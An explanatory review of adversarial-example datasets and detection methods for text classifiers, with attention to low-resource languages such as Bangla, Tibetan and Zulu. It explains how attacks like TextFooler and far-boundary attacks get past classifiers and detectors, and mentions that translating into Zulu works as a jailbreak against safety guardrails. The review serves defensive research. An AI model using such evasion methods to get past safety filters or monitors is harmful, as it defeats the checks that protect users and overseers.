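# Adversarial attack datasets and detection baselines for low-resource languages

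## What are attack datasets and detectors, and which languages are low-resource?

An attack dataset is a published collection of texts altered or written to make a language system fail. A detector is a method that flags such texts as they arrive. Researchers need attack datasets to build and test detectors. English has large attack datasets and some standard detectors. Most other languages have neither, and a few have several small collections that are hard to compare.

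An adversarial example is an input changed so that a model gets it wrong while a human reader would still give it the original label. For example, a sentiment classifier, which sorts reviews into positive and negative, might label the invented film review "A dull film with a silly ending" as negative, but label it positive after an attacker replaces "silly" with "foolish". Any English speaker would still read the review as negative. The classifier that the attacker set out to fool is called the victim model.

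In symbols, let F be the classifier, x the original text, y its correct label and x′ the altered text. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

F(x) = y, F(x′) ≠ y, and x′ keeps the meaning of x for a human reader.

Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts*, a case study on Tibetan, explain that F computes a probability for every possible label and outputs the most probable one, so an attacker only has to make some wrong label the most probable. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, include the human reader in the formula as an "oracle" and require the classifier to agree with the oracle on the original text, since a review that the classifier already gets wrong needs no attack.

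No program can directly check whether an attack preserves a sentence's meaning, so attack software uses a stand-in. TextFooler, a common word-swapping attack, turns the original and altered sentences into lists of numbers and accepts the change if the lists are similar enough (a cosine similarity above 0.5, where 1 means that they point in the same direction). Such checks often accept changes that alter the meaning. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1.5 million attacks on English classifiers, gives an example in which an attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", and the classifier correctly switched from negative to positive.

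Asthana and colleagues had five crowd workers rate each of 5,581 attacked texts, and only 67.6% kept their original label. The share was about 81% for toxic comments and about half for sentiment. Cao and colleagues cite AdvGLUE, another English benchmark, whose builders found that around 90% of automatic attacks either changed the meaning or split the annotators. These figures don't contradict each other, because the first uses a median rating and the second uses agreement among annotators. For their own Tibetan set, Cao and colleagues kept an attack only if all three annotators scored it 4 or 5 out of 5 for closeness to the original.

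### Altered texts, adversarial prompts and harmful prompts

Papers on "adversarial" text often merge three different things. The first is the adversarial example just described. The second is the adversarial prompt, which is written to get past a language model's safeguards (a "jailbreak") or to override its instructions ("prompt injection"). The third is the harmful prompt, which requests something harmful, whether or not it is disguised.

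*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates evasion, which it classes as an attack on predictive AI (systems that classify), from prompt injection, which it classes as an attack on generative AI. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a security study, makes finer distinctions. Its detectors check separately for injection, meaning text intended to redirect the original task; jailbreaks, meaning input intended to bypass safeguards; and harmful content, meaning text that gives real help towards harm. Under the last criterion, a text that merely discusses a harmful topic counts as benign.

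A detector built for one kind of attack is unlikely to work on another. Many detectors of altered text look for traces of the edit, such as a rare word where a common one would be natural. A harmful request written in ordinary language contains no edit for them to find. A harmful-content classifier will not flag the doctored film review, because the review's content is harmless.

An adversarial prompt can be fluent and polite, contain no toxic words and still lead a model to produce something dangerous. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) gives this as the reason classifiers that do well on overtly harmful text can miss jailbreaks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports 91% accuracy on openly harmful prompts but 24% on new, disguised ones. Researchers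 have rarely tested harmful-content filters on jailbreaks, according to *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025). Some developers instead train separate detectors on jailbreak and injection prompts.

The distinction between a harmful prompt and an adversarial one is less clear outside English. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) counts translation into Zulu as one of twelve families of jailbreak attack. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a safety dataset for ten African languages, uses much the same procedure for its Zulu prompts, which were machine-translated from English and corrected by human reviewers, but labels them simply "unsafe". The difference is whether the assumed writer is an attacker who picks Zulu to get past safeguards or a Zulu speaker who asks for something harmful in their own language. The wording can be identical, so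 a dataset has to record which case its builders had in mind.

### What goes into a dataset and a baseline

A usable dataset of altered texts needs the original of each text, the correct label, the victim model (the classifier under attack) and the attack settings. The victim model matters because an edit that changes one classifier's prediction may not change another's. TCAB lists three victim models (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all widely used language models that its builders trained further as classifiers), twelve attack methods and a limit of 500 queries to the victim per text. Its builders attacked only texts that the victim had classified correctly and kept only the successful attacks.

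They also put all versions of a source text in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise a detector could be trained on one altered copy of "A dull film with a silly ending", be tested on another, and score well by memorizing the review.

The builder also has to choose clean texts, and Yoo and colleagues describe two ways to do so. The builder can attack one batch of texts and take the clean examples from another, which does not fix the proportion of attacks to clean texts. Or the builder can take both from the same batch, in which case the proportion depends on how often the attack succeeds. Neither method includes failed attacks, although a real attacker who cannot see the victim's output will send many of them.

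Harmful prompts have no original to pair with, so the benign half of the dataset has to come from another source. Azime and colleagues started from scenarios set in a particular country and had a language model write two safe and two unsafe prompts for each. Because the prompts for each scenario differ only in intent, it is harder for a detector to succeed by spotting a sensitive topic. Detectors for this kind of data are usually guard models, which are separate models that label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe.

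A baseline is a standard method, run under stated conditions, that new methods are compared with. If a new detector catches 85% of attacks, we can tell whether it improves on an older one only by running both on the same texts, with attacks on the same victim model and the same limit on false alarms. Yoo and colleagues compared detectors this way for 30 combinations of dataset, attack and victim model.

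Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) also report baselines under an identical protocol in *destroR*, a study of Bangla, but these baselines are two existing English attack methods, which they compare with their own. Someone building a detector can test it on baseline attacks but still needs other detectors to compare it with.

### How to score an attack and a detector

Suppose an attacker alters 250 reviews that the victim classifies correctly, and the changes flip the victim's label on 100 of them. The attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its aim, is 100/250, or 40%. This rate depends on the attack and the victim and doesn't involve a detector. It also counts every flip as a success, even if the attack changed the review's meaning. If only 67.6% of the flipped reviews kept their meaning, as in the TCAB sample, the rate of genuine successes would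 be about 27%.

Adversarial prompts have no classifier label to flip, so a person or, often, an LLM judge (a language model used to label other models' responses) has to decide whether the response gave the attacker what they wanted. In a low-resource language, the model may deflect instead of helping or refusing, usually because it did not understand the request.

Now mix the 100 successful attacks with 400 clean reviews and run a detector over all 500.

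| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked reviews | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean reviews | 40 | 360 | 400 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that the detector flags: 80/100, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean reviews that it flags by mistake: 40/400, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged reviews that really are attacks: 80/120, or about 67%. F1 combines precision with the true positive rate in a single number, their harmonic mean, which works out as

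F1 = 2 × 80 / (2 × 80 + 40 + 20) ≈ 0.73.

F1 changes with the mix of texts, even if the detector stays the same. With 100 clean reviews instead of 400, the same detector would raise 10 false alarms and its F1 would be 0.84. With 10,000 clean reviews, which is closer to real traffic, it would raise 1,000 false alarms and its F1 would drop to about 0.14. F1 scores from papers that use different mixes are therefore not comparable.

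Yoo and colleagues define TPR in words that describe precision, but their figures fit the usual meaning of TPR. If attacks and clean texts are equal in number, a TPR of 96.6% at their fixed FPR of 10% implies an F1 of 93.5%, which matches the figure they report.

All of these depend on a threshold. Most detectors give each text a score and flag it if the score passes the threshold, so a lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. AUC (also written AUROC) doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random clean text, and 0.5 is chance. It has to be computed from the scores, because the table of counts doesn't contain enough information. For example, suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four clean texts score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The attack has the higher score in eleven of the twelve possible pairs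 of an attack and a clean text, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

A detector can have a high AUC and still be nearly useless in practice. If a tenth of clean prompts score above every attack and the rest score below every attack, the AUC is 0.90. But an operator who tolerates false alarms on only 5% of clean prompts has to set the threshold within that top tenth, above all the attacks, so the detector catches none of them.

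A real detector can have a high AUC and still catch few attacks at a low false positive rate. Tehabsim and colleagues tested one that reads the internal activity of the language model Llama-2. On the prompts translated into Zulu, it had an AUC of 0.902 but caught only 3.4% of them with the false positive rate capped at 5%. On a different family of attacks, its detection rate rose from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A detector's score should therefore be reported with the false positive rate at which it was measured.

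### Which languages count as low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few labelled datasets or language tools, however many people speak it. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) provides the most familiar scale. It sorts languages into six classes based on their unlabelled text, measured by the number of Wikipedia pages, and their labelled data, measured by the number of entries in two large dataset catalogues.

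| Class | Name | Data available in 2020 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | Swahili, Amharic, Zulu |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | Bengali, Indonesian |
| 4 | Underdogs | Text comparable to class 5, less labelled data | Hungarian, Korean |
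| 5 | Winners | Plenty of both | English, Spanish |

Class 0 alone holds 2,191 languages, 88% of those they classified. Class 5 holds seven.

Not all papers use this scale to define "low-resource". *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers, found little agreement on what the term means. The most common criterion was a lack of labelled data, but authors also cited missing software tools, few speakers or a shortage of researchers. The term can be applied broadly. For example, *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) lists both Hungarian, which is in class 4, and Swahili as low-resource.

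The number of speakers is a poor guide to whether a language is low-resource. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) compared speaker populations with the number of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Population explained only about 30% of the variation in the number of models between languages. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million.

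Bangla (also called Bengali) has more than 230 million speakers and plenty of plain text. *Oral to Web* (2026) points out that one collection of 8.8 billion words and word pieces in eleven Indian languages includes Bangla but leaves out the region's smaller languages. Ahmed and colleagues still call Bangla low-resource "for this purpose", meaning research on adversarial attacks. That description is fair because English attack methods assume a database of synonyms, large collections of paraphrases and tools for checking the output. Bangla lacks these, and even millions of web pages don't provide a list of synonyms that are safe to substitute. Bangla words also take many forms, and its writers often mix two languages within one utterance (code-switching) or spell Bangla in Latin letters.

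Conversely, although Swahili and Amharic are one resource class below Bangla, Azime and colleagues provide nearly 2,000 prompts in each language, which native speakers labelled safe or unsafe.

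## How do detectors of altered text work, and what are they tested on in English?

Most word-swapping attacks work by trial and error: the software changes a word, runs the victim model again and stops as soon as the label flips. The finished text therefore tends to contain a few odd words, and one more small change can often flip the label back. English detectors exploit these side effects using word counts, synonym dictionaries, language models or large training sets, which many other languages lack.

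### Two English benchmarks from 2022

Yoo and colleagues needed up to 44 hours to produce 5,000 altered film reviews with one attack method, so they generated their attacks in advance and published them. Their benchmark covers four datasets: IMDB (film reviews with a median length of 161 words), Yelp (restaurant reviews, 152 words), AG-News (news items on four topics, 44 words) and SST-2 (snippets of film reviews, 16 words). The attacked models are BERT, RoBERTa and two older kinds of neural network, a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM.

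All four attacks replace words, but they choose the replacements differently. TextFooler uses word embeddings, which give words with similar uses similar numerical codes. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, a large database of English words and their meanings. BAE uses BERT to suggest words that fit the sentence. TF-adjusted is a version of TextFooler that requires a similarity of at least 0.98 between the old and new sentences, instead of 0.84, to better preserve meaning. Against BERT on IMDB, this stricter check cuts the success rate from 99% to 11%. On SST-2, TF-adjusted succeeded on only about 80 of 1,700 texts, too few for a test. Yoo and colleagues tested their detectors on all the remaining combinations of dataset and attack, with BERT and RoBERTa as the attacked models, for a total of 30 settings.

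Asthana and colleagues built TCAB for the slightly different task of identifying which attack, if any, produced a text. They expected many attackers to use convenient public software, whose traces could help expose a campaign. Three of their six datasets cover sentiment (film reviews and tweets about climate change) and three contain toxic comments. In the toxic datasets, they attacked only comments that the victim model had correctly labelled toxic, because people who post abuse usually want it to pass as harmless.

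TCAB also includes attacks that change letters instead of whole words. One of these, DeepWordBug, altered only about 20% of the words on average but produced more successful attacks than any other method. As a baseline, Asthana and colleagues trained a detector on BERT's representation of each text and on hand-designed features of the text and of the attacked model's behaviour. The detector distinguished attacks from clean texts with 91.7% accuracy and identified the attack method correctly 66.7% of the time.

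*Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) reuses the altered texts that Yoo and colleagues published and compares them with ordinary texts from unrelated datasets, such as restaurant reviews fed to a news classifier. In BERT and RoBERTa, which process a text in twelve successive layers, the unrelated texts stood out from the first layer onwards, while the altered texts looked normal until about the tenth. A detector that uses the attacked model's internal activity should therefore use the last layers, and a method that spots off-topic text well may miss attacks.

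Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) examined the same benchmark in *ADDMU* and found a flaw that makes several detectors look better than they are.

### Changing words back: FGWS and WDR

An attacker who needs a synonym that fools the victim often ends up with a rare one. Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions (FGWS), which Mozes and colleagues introduced in 2021, reverses such swaps. It replaces every word that is rare in the victim's training data with a more common synonym, then measures how far the victim's confidence falls. Let x be the incoming text, x* the version with common synonyms, ŷ the label that the victim gives x, and p the victim's probability for that label. The score is

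s(x) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x*).

For example, the victim might label the doctored review "A dull film with a foolish ending" positive with a probability of 0.62. If "foolish" is rare in the training data, FGWS might replace it with "silly". If the probability of "positive" then falls to 0.15, the score is 0.47, and FGWS flags the review if its threshold is lower than that. In a clean review, replacing a rare word with a common synonym should barely change the victim's confidence.

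FGWS needs word counts, which are easy to get from the victim model's training data, and a synonym dictionary, which is harder to find. It also needs some attacks in advance to set the frequency below which a word counts as rare.

FGWS works well against PWWS, with an AUC of 0.91 for BERT on IMDB, but its AUC is only 0.71 against BAE, which picks words that suit the context and need not be rare. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, suggest that FGWS does well against PWWS because both take their synonyms from WordNet. The detector can often undo the attack with the same dictionary. A test in another language could also overstate how well FGWS works if the attack and the detector shared a dictionary. An attacker who knows about FGWS can also stick to common words. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized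 Substitution and Vote* (2021) gives this as a likely reason for FGWS's poor results against informed attackers.

Misspellings are a more basic problem for FGWS because if an attacker turns "silly" into "sillly", there is no dictionary entry to look up. Zhang and colleagues therefore left FGWS out of their tests on the two attacks that change characters, DeepWordBug and TextBugger.

They also found FGWS unstable on SST-2, whose texts average 20 words by their count. With an LSTM as the victim, its F1 was 0.81 against PWWS and 0.57 against TextFooler. They attribute this to the length of the texts, because FGWS replaces only a few words in each and the outcome depends heavily on which words happen to be rare. Length can't be the whole explanation, since the LSTM scores also differ on the much longer IMDB reviews, at 0.82 and 0.68. But it does seem to matter, because with BERT as the victim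 the two scores are almost equal on IMDB and eight points apart on SST-2. This is a concern for low-resource languages, where multilingual topic datasets also consist of short texts.

A detector can do without the dictionary if it removes words instead of replacing them. This is the idea behind Word-level Differential Reaction (WDR), from Mosca, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*. WDR takes out each word in turn and reads the victim's logits, the raw scores for each label before the victim converts them into probabilities. Let x∖i be the text without word i and z(c | x∖i) the logit for label c. In essence, the reaction to word i is

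WDR(i) = z(ŷ | x∖i) − max z(c | x∖i), where the maximum runs over all labels c other than ŷ.

The value is positive if the victim keeps its label without the word and negative if the label depended on that word. In the doctored review, removing "foolish" might leave logits of 0.4 for positive and 1.6 for negative, so the reaction is −1.2. According to Mosca and colleagues, a negative value often marks a word that an attacker has replaced. However, the label of a clean text can also depend on one word, especially if the text is short. WDR therefore passes the reactions for the whole text to a second classifier, which is trained on clean and attacked examples to recognize suspicious patterns.

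WDR mainly needs attacked examples to train on. Training it for Amharic, for instance, would first require an attack that works in Amharic, and word-swapping attacks need synonyms or their own language model. So WDR still indirectly requires a dictionary unless the attacked examples come from elsewhere.

However, a detector trained on one set of attacks may also work on others. Mosca and colleagues report that WDR generalizes well across victims, datasets and word-level attacks. Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues (2023) tested this in *VoteTRANS* by training WDR on a single combination (PWWS attacks on film reviews, with a smaller version of BERT as the victim) and running it on fourteen. Its average F1 was 0.85, against 0.78 for FGWS. Its lowest F1 was 0.69, on short film reviews altered with BAE, where FGWS scored 0.29.

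### Measuring how unusual a text is: RDE

Yoo and colleagues proposed robust density estimation (RDE), which checks a text without changing its words. RDE starts from the feature vector, the list of numbers that the victim model computes for a text just before choosing a label. In BERT, this vector has 768 entries. The vectors of clean texts with the same label form a cluster. An altered text's vector often falls outside the cluster for its new label, because the attacker moved it only just across the boundary between labels.

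RDE describes each cluster with a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional form of the bell curve. For an incoming text with feature vector v and predicted label ŷ, the score is the log density

log p(v | ŷ) = −½ (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ) − ½ log det Σ + constant.

Here μ is the average feature vector of training texts with label ŷ, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the entries vary and how they vary together. The first term falls as the text's feature vector moves away from μ, and fastest in directions in which clean texts hardly vary. RDE flags texts with low density.

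Σ is hard to estimate, partly because some directions in BERT's feature space have almost no variance (around 10⁻¹²). The formula in effect divides by the variance, so tiny errors become enormous. Yoo and colleagues first use kernel principal component analysis to compress the 768 entries to 100, keeping the directions, including curved ones, that account for most of the variation. To handle outliers, their method by default fits the Gaussian to just over half of the training texts in each class, choosing the subset whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant (the most compact cluster).

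For BERT on Yelp with TextFooler attacks, these steps raised the AUC from 0.67 with a plain Gaussian to 0.96 with RDE. RDE had the best AUC in 29 of the 30 settings. In the other, PWWS on SST-2, FGWS beat it by a tenth of a percentage point. Yoo and colleagues also tried flagging texts to which the language model GPT-2 assigned low probability. This was better than chance but too weak to be useful, evidently because good attacks are too fluent to detect by odd wording alone. For BERT on IMDB with TextFooler attacks, its AUC was 0.77.

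RDE works much less well on short texts. At a false positive rate of 10%, it detected 97% of TextFooler's attacks on BERT for IMDB and 96% for AG-News, but only 66% for SST-2, where it detected 48% of BAE's attacks. The results also worsened when Yoo and colleagues included failed attacks among those to be detected. The drop was large for BAE and TF-adjusted, which fail often. However, some failed attacks are nearly identical to clean text, so it isn't clear that a detector should flag them.

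RDE works without a dictionary or example attacks, but it needs a well-trained victim model and plenty of that model's training text. Yoo and colleagues fitted it on 8,000 texts. With 100 dimensions, the covariance matrix for each label has 5,050 distinct entries to estimate. If a label has 100 training texts or fewer, the matrix has no inverse, so the formula fails. A few hundred texts would allow a calculation but give a poor estimate. Someone with a small dataset could keep fewer dimensions, at the risk of discarding the ones in which attacks stand out.

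### Rewriting the text many times: MLMD and VoteTRANS

Masked language models such as BERT and RoBERTa learn by filling in blanks in ordinary text, so they tend to replace a strange word with a normal one. Zhang and colleagues use this in MLMD (masked language model-based detection). MLMD blanks out each word in turn, has a masked language model suggest the three likeliest fillers, and runs the victim on every refilled copy. With n words and k fillers for each, the score is the share of copies that keep the original label:

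S(x) = (number of refilled copies that the victim labels ŷ) / (n × k).

The doctored review has seven words, so there are 21 copies. If the victim model labels 12 positive and 9 negative, the score is 12/21, or 0.57. Clean texts usually score close to 1, because replacing one word with a plausible alternative seldom changes the label. MLMD flags a text if its score falls below a threshold. The standard form of MLMD doesn't train a detector, but it still needs some attacked examples, which Zhang and colleagues used along with clean ones to choose the threshold.

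Zhang and colleagues compared MLMD with FGWS and WDR in 48 settings, which combined three datasets, four victim models and four attacks. Two of the attacks swap words and two change characters. They used equal numbers of clean and attacked texts. MLMD's accuracy was 0.94 to 0.98 on AG-News and 0.78 to 0.90 on SST-2. MLMD did best in most of the comparisons, but FGWS, for example, did slightly better against PWWS when the victim was an LSTM trained on SST-2.

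Zhang and colleagues tried three masked language models as the source of fillers. With BERT as the victim and TextFooler as the attack, filling the blanks with RoBERTa instead of BERT raised accuracy on SST-2 from 0.84 to 0.90. They attribute the improvement partly to RoBERTa's far more varied training text. On AG-News they also tried leaving the blanks unfilled, which lowered scores by only about one to five points. Much of the signal therefore comes from hiding the suspicious word, as in WDR, and the fillers add to it. This is encouraging for languages without a strong masked language model. But all three models were good English models, so these tests don't show how well a bad one would work. Poor fillers could also flip the labels of clean texts and cause false alarms.

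MLMD is also slow, because an average IMDB review of 215 words requires 645 runs of the victim model. Zhang and colleagues suggest running copies of the victim model in parallel or masking only selected words.

VoteTRANS, from Nguyen-Son and colleagues, also makes many altered copies, but it turns an attacker's own software against the attack. For each word in the text, it takes the replacements that a chosen attack would try and puts them in one at a time. The victim labels each copy. So can one or more "support" classifiers, other models trained on the same task. VoteTRANS then holds a vote for each word:

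flag x if, for any word i, the most common label among the copies for word i is not ŷ, or ties with another label.

In one example, an attack on a news item about wireless public transport replaces "wireless" with "radiocommunication", and the victim model's label changes from science and technology to business. VoteTRANS substitutes words such as "radio" and "wireless" in the same position. The votes for these versions go to science and technology, which disagrees with the business label for the incoming text, so VoteTRANS flags it.

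VoteTRANS does not require training a detector or setting a threshold. In the fourteen settings described above, its average F1 was 0.93, compared with 0.85 for WDR and 0.78 for FGWS. For this result, VoteTRANS used the same attack as the attacker, but a real defender may not know which attack that is. When Nguyen-Son and colleagues always used PWWS instead, the scores changed little on long and medium texts. On short film reviews altered with BAE, F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.66, slightly below WDR's score.

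Without a threshold, an operator can't directly choose the false positive rate. Nguyen-Son and colleagues report F1 and recall (the true positive rate) on balanced data, so the false positive rate can be calculated. For short film reviews altered with PWWS, the rate works out as follows.

| Detector | F1 | Attacks caught | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | 0.79 | 68% | about 4% |
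| WDR | 0.74 | 85% | about 45% |
| VoteTRANS | 0.84 | 88% | about 22% |

VoteTRANS has the best F1, but it flags more than a fifth of the clean reviews as altered. FGWS catches fewer attacks but raises far fewer false alarms, so it could well be the better choice if most of the incoming text is clean, despite its lower F1.

The main language resource VoteTRANS needs is a source of word substitutes, which is WordNet when it runs with PWWS. But it can also run with other attacks, including DeepWordBug, which only swaps, inserts, deletes or substitutes letters and so needs no dictionary. Against PWWS attacks on a CNN trained on AG-News, VoteTRANS with DeepWordBug and no support classifier had an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.95 when it used PWWS. Changing letters in the suspicious word was apparently enough to break the attack. This is only one setting in English, but it is the most promising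 result here for a language without a synonym dictionary. Adding a support classifier raised F1 by about 0.01 in this setting, but it makes the method slower. On IMDB, VoteTRANS with RoBERTa as support took about nine times as long as FGWS or WDR. Clean texts take longest because VoteTRANS stops at the first suspicious word, and in a clean text it has to check every word.

### Attacks that don't stop when the label flips

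Yin and colleagues noticed that most attacks in these tests produce texts near the victim model's decision boundary, where two labels are almost equally probable, because the attack software stops as soon as the predicted label changes. They suspected that many detectors were mostly picking out texts that the victim model classified with low confidence.

To check, they tried a simple detector, maximum softmax probability (MSP), which flags a text if the victim's highest label probability is low. MSP needs no language resources. For TextFooler attacks on BERT, it had an AUC of 0.88 on SST-2 and 0.975 on AG-News, slightly better than RDE's 0.865 and 0.97. Chiang and Lee had also found that the victim's highest probability is an excellent indicator of altered text. So on standard attacks, RDE's statistics added little or nothing to that probability, which the victim already produces. Yoo and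 colleagues didn't include MSP in their 30 comparisons.

Yin and colleagues then ran what they call far-boundary attacks, which continue until the victim model gives the wrong label a high probability, at least 0.9 on most datasets. The table gives the share of TextFooler's attacks on BERT that each detector caught with the false positive rate capped at 10%.

| Detector | SST-2, standard | SST-2, far-boundary | AG-News, standard | AG-News, far-boundary |
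|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 64% | 31% | 95% | 82% |
| RDE | 63% | 32% | 96% | 72% |
| FGWS | 63% | 62% | 83% | 85% |
| ADDMU | 67% | 62% | 99% | 98% |

MSP and RDE lose about half of their detections on SST-2, while FGWS hardly changes. The longer search makes the victim model more confident, but it doesn't make the substituted words more common. In an earlier, smaller test, Yoo and colleagues made the attacks on IMDB more confident, and RDE's AUC fell by three to five points while that of FGWS rose slightly.

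Yin and colleagues overstate the problem when they describe some of the far-boundary results as worse than random guessing. They compare F1 scores such as RDE's 0.45 on SST-2 with 0.50, the F1 of a detector that flags half of all texts at random. But RDE was allowed to flag only 10% of clean texts, and a random detector under the same limit would have an F1 of about 0.17. RDE's AUC on those attacks was 0.815, well above chance, and its F1 on AG-News was 0.79. Still, the drop from catching two thirds of attacks to catching one third is serious.

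Despite their extra changes, far-boundary attacks kept the meaning of the text almost as well as standard attacks when Yin and colleagues had people rate both on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages for standard and far-boundary attacks were 3.96 and 3.90 on SST-2, and 4.11 and 4.08 on Yelp. Yoo and colleagues found that still more extreme attacks, which could evade RDE, introduced grammatical errors and distorted the meaning. An attacker can apparently raise the classifier's confidence in the wrong label to some extent before the text suffers.

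Yin and colleagues' own detector, ADDMU, measures the victim's uncertainty in two ways that don't depend on the probability it gives to the original text. For model uncertainty, it runs the victim ten times on the same text, each time with a random 20% of its internal units switched off, and computes the variance of the label probabilities. For data uncertainty, it masks random words to make up to 100 copies x₁, …, x_N and computes

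DU(x) = (1/N) × Σ (1 − p(ŷ | xⱼ)), summed over the N copies,

which is large if the victim loses confidence when words disappear. ADDMU then compares both measures with those of known clean texts. If only 2% of clean texts have a model uncertainty as high as this one and 5% have a data uncertainty as high, the two p-values are 0.02 and 0.05. ADDMU multiplies them and flags the text if the product is small enough.

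ADDMU needs clean texts from the same source and some attacks to tune its settings, but no dictionary or additional language model. On SST-2, its detection rate for TextBugger also fell, from 73% to 51%, when the attacks kept altering a text until the classifier was confident in the wrong label.

A low detection rate may come from a poor attack dataset as well as a poor detector, because some attacks change a text's sentiment for human readers. When Yin and colleagues had workers relabel SST-2 reviews that BAE had altered, the sentiment had changed in 14% of the attacks that ADDMU caught and 60% of those it missed.

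### What each detector needs

*On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2023) presents UAPAD, a detector for people who have a classifier but not its training data. UAPAD computes a single vector that pushes the label towards a fixed result when added to the classifier's numerical representation of almost any text. It then adds a weak version of this vector to each incoming text. A clean text usually keeps its label, while an altered text's label tends to flip because the text lies closer to the boundary between labels. The vector can be computed from unrelated text, and checking a text takes only about 5% longer than ordinary classification. UAPAD had the best accuracy in 15 of 18 settings. However, it relies on altered texts lying near the boundary, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it on attacks that produce texts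 far from the boundary.

Even in English, scores for the same detector, dataset and attack can differ between papers. Gao and colleagues report much lower scores for the older detectors than other groups do. For TextFooler attacks on BERT with AG-News, they give FGWS an F1 of 0.60, while Yoo and colleagues report 0.86 and Zhang and colleagues 0.87. For the same attack on IMDB, they give RDE 0.76 instead of 0.94. Gao and colleagues made their attacks from the victim's training texts, whereas Yoo and colleagues used test texts, which may explain part of the gap.

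The table lists what someone would need, besides the victim model, to build each detector in another language. "Example attacks" means attacks needed to train or tune the detector. Every detector needs attacks for testing.

| Detector | Language resource | Example attacks | Weak points in English tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | Word frequencies and a synonym dictionary | Yes, to set the frequency limit | Character changes, short texts, attacks that use common words |
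| WDR | None directly, but the attacks it learns from may need synonyms or a language model | Yes, to train a classifier | Short texts |
| RDE | Thousands of the victim's training texts | No | Short texts, far-boundary attacks |
| MLMD | A good masked language model | Yes, to set the threshold | Short texts, many runs of the victim |
| VoteTRANS | Word substitutes from an attack tool, or possibly just letter changes; optionally a second classifier | No | False alarms on short texts, slow on clean texts |
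| MSP | None | No | Far-boundary attacks |
| ADDMU | Clean texts from the same source | Yes, to tune its settings | Some far-boundary attacks, tasks that compare two sentences |
| UAPAD | Some text, which can be unrelated to the task | No | Lower scores on long reviews |

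## How have attacks on text classifiers been adapted to low-resource languages?

Testing a detector in Tibetan or Bangla requires attacks that work in that language. Researchers have mostly adapted English attacks, dropping the steps for which the language has no tools and finding substitutes for the others. The adapted attacks often fool classifiers. It is less clear whether the altered texts keep their meaning, because most of the missing tools are those that would check it.

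### What TextFooler needs from a language

Many English studies use TextFooler as a baseline attack, so it is a natural one to adapt. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) designed it in *Is BERT Really Robust?* for an attacker who cannot see inside the victim model but can send it texts and read the probability of each label.

TextFooler first ranks the words by importance. It deletes each word w in turn and runs the victim on the rest. If x is the text, y its correct label and x∖w the text without the word, the importance of w is

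I(w) = P(y | x) − P(y | x∖w).

If deleting w changes the label to y′, TextFooler adds the rise in the probability of y′, which is P(y′ | x∖w) − P(y′ | x).

Suppose the victim classifier labels "A dull film with a silly ending" negative with a probability of 0.80. Removing "dull" lowers that probability to 0.65, so the importance of "dull" is 0.15. Removing "silly" lowers it to 0.45 and flips the label to positive. Because the label flips, TextFooler adds the 0.35 fall in the negative probability to the 0.35 rise in the positive probability, from 0.20 to 0.55. This gives "silly" an importance of 0.70, so TextFooler tries to replace it first.

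TextFooler leaves stop words such as "the" and "when" alone, because changing them tends to break the grammar. For each of the other words, it looks up to 50 substitutes in a set of word embeddings designed for finding synonyms, and keeps those with a cosine similarity above 0.7. It then uses a part-of-speech tagger to remove substitutes of the wrong type, such as the noun "nonsense" for the adjective "silly". Finally, it discards any substitute that fails the sentence similarity check, which uses a sentence encoder. If one of the remaining substitutes flips the label, the attack ends. Otherwise, TextFooler keeps the one that lowers the victim's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

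The attack depends heavily on the word ranking, which needs only the victim model. When Jin and colleagues chose the words at random instead, BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 68.3% on short film reviews and from 12.5% to 80.8% on news. Removing the sentence encoder lowered accuracy on the film reviews from 11.5% to 6.2% and reduced the number of queries needed, but the substitutes got worse. In "their computer animated faces are very expressive", TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective" when it used the encoder and with "diction" when it didn't.

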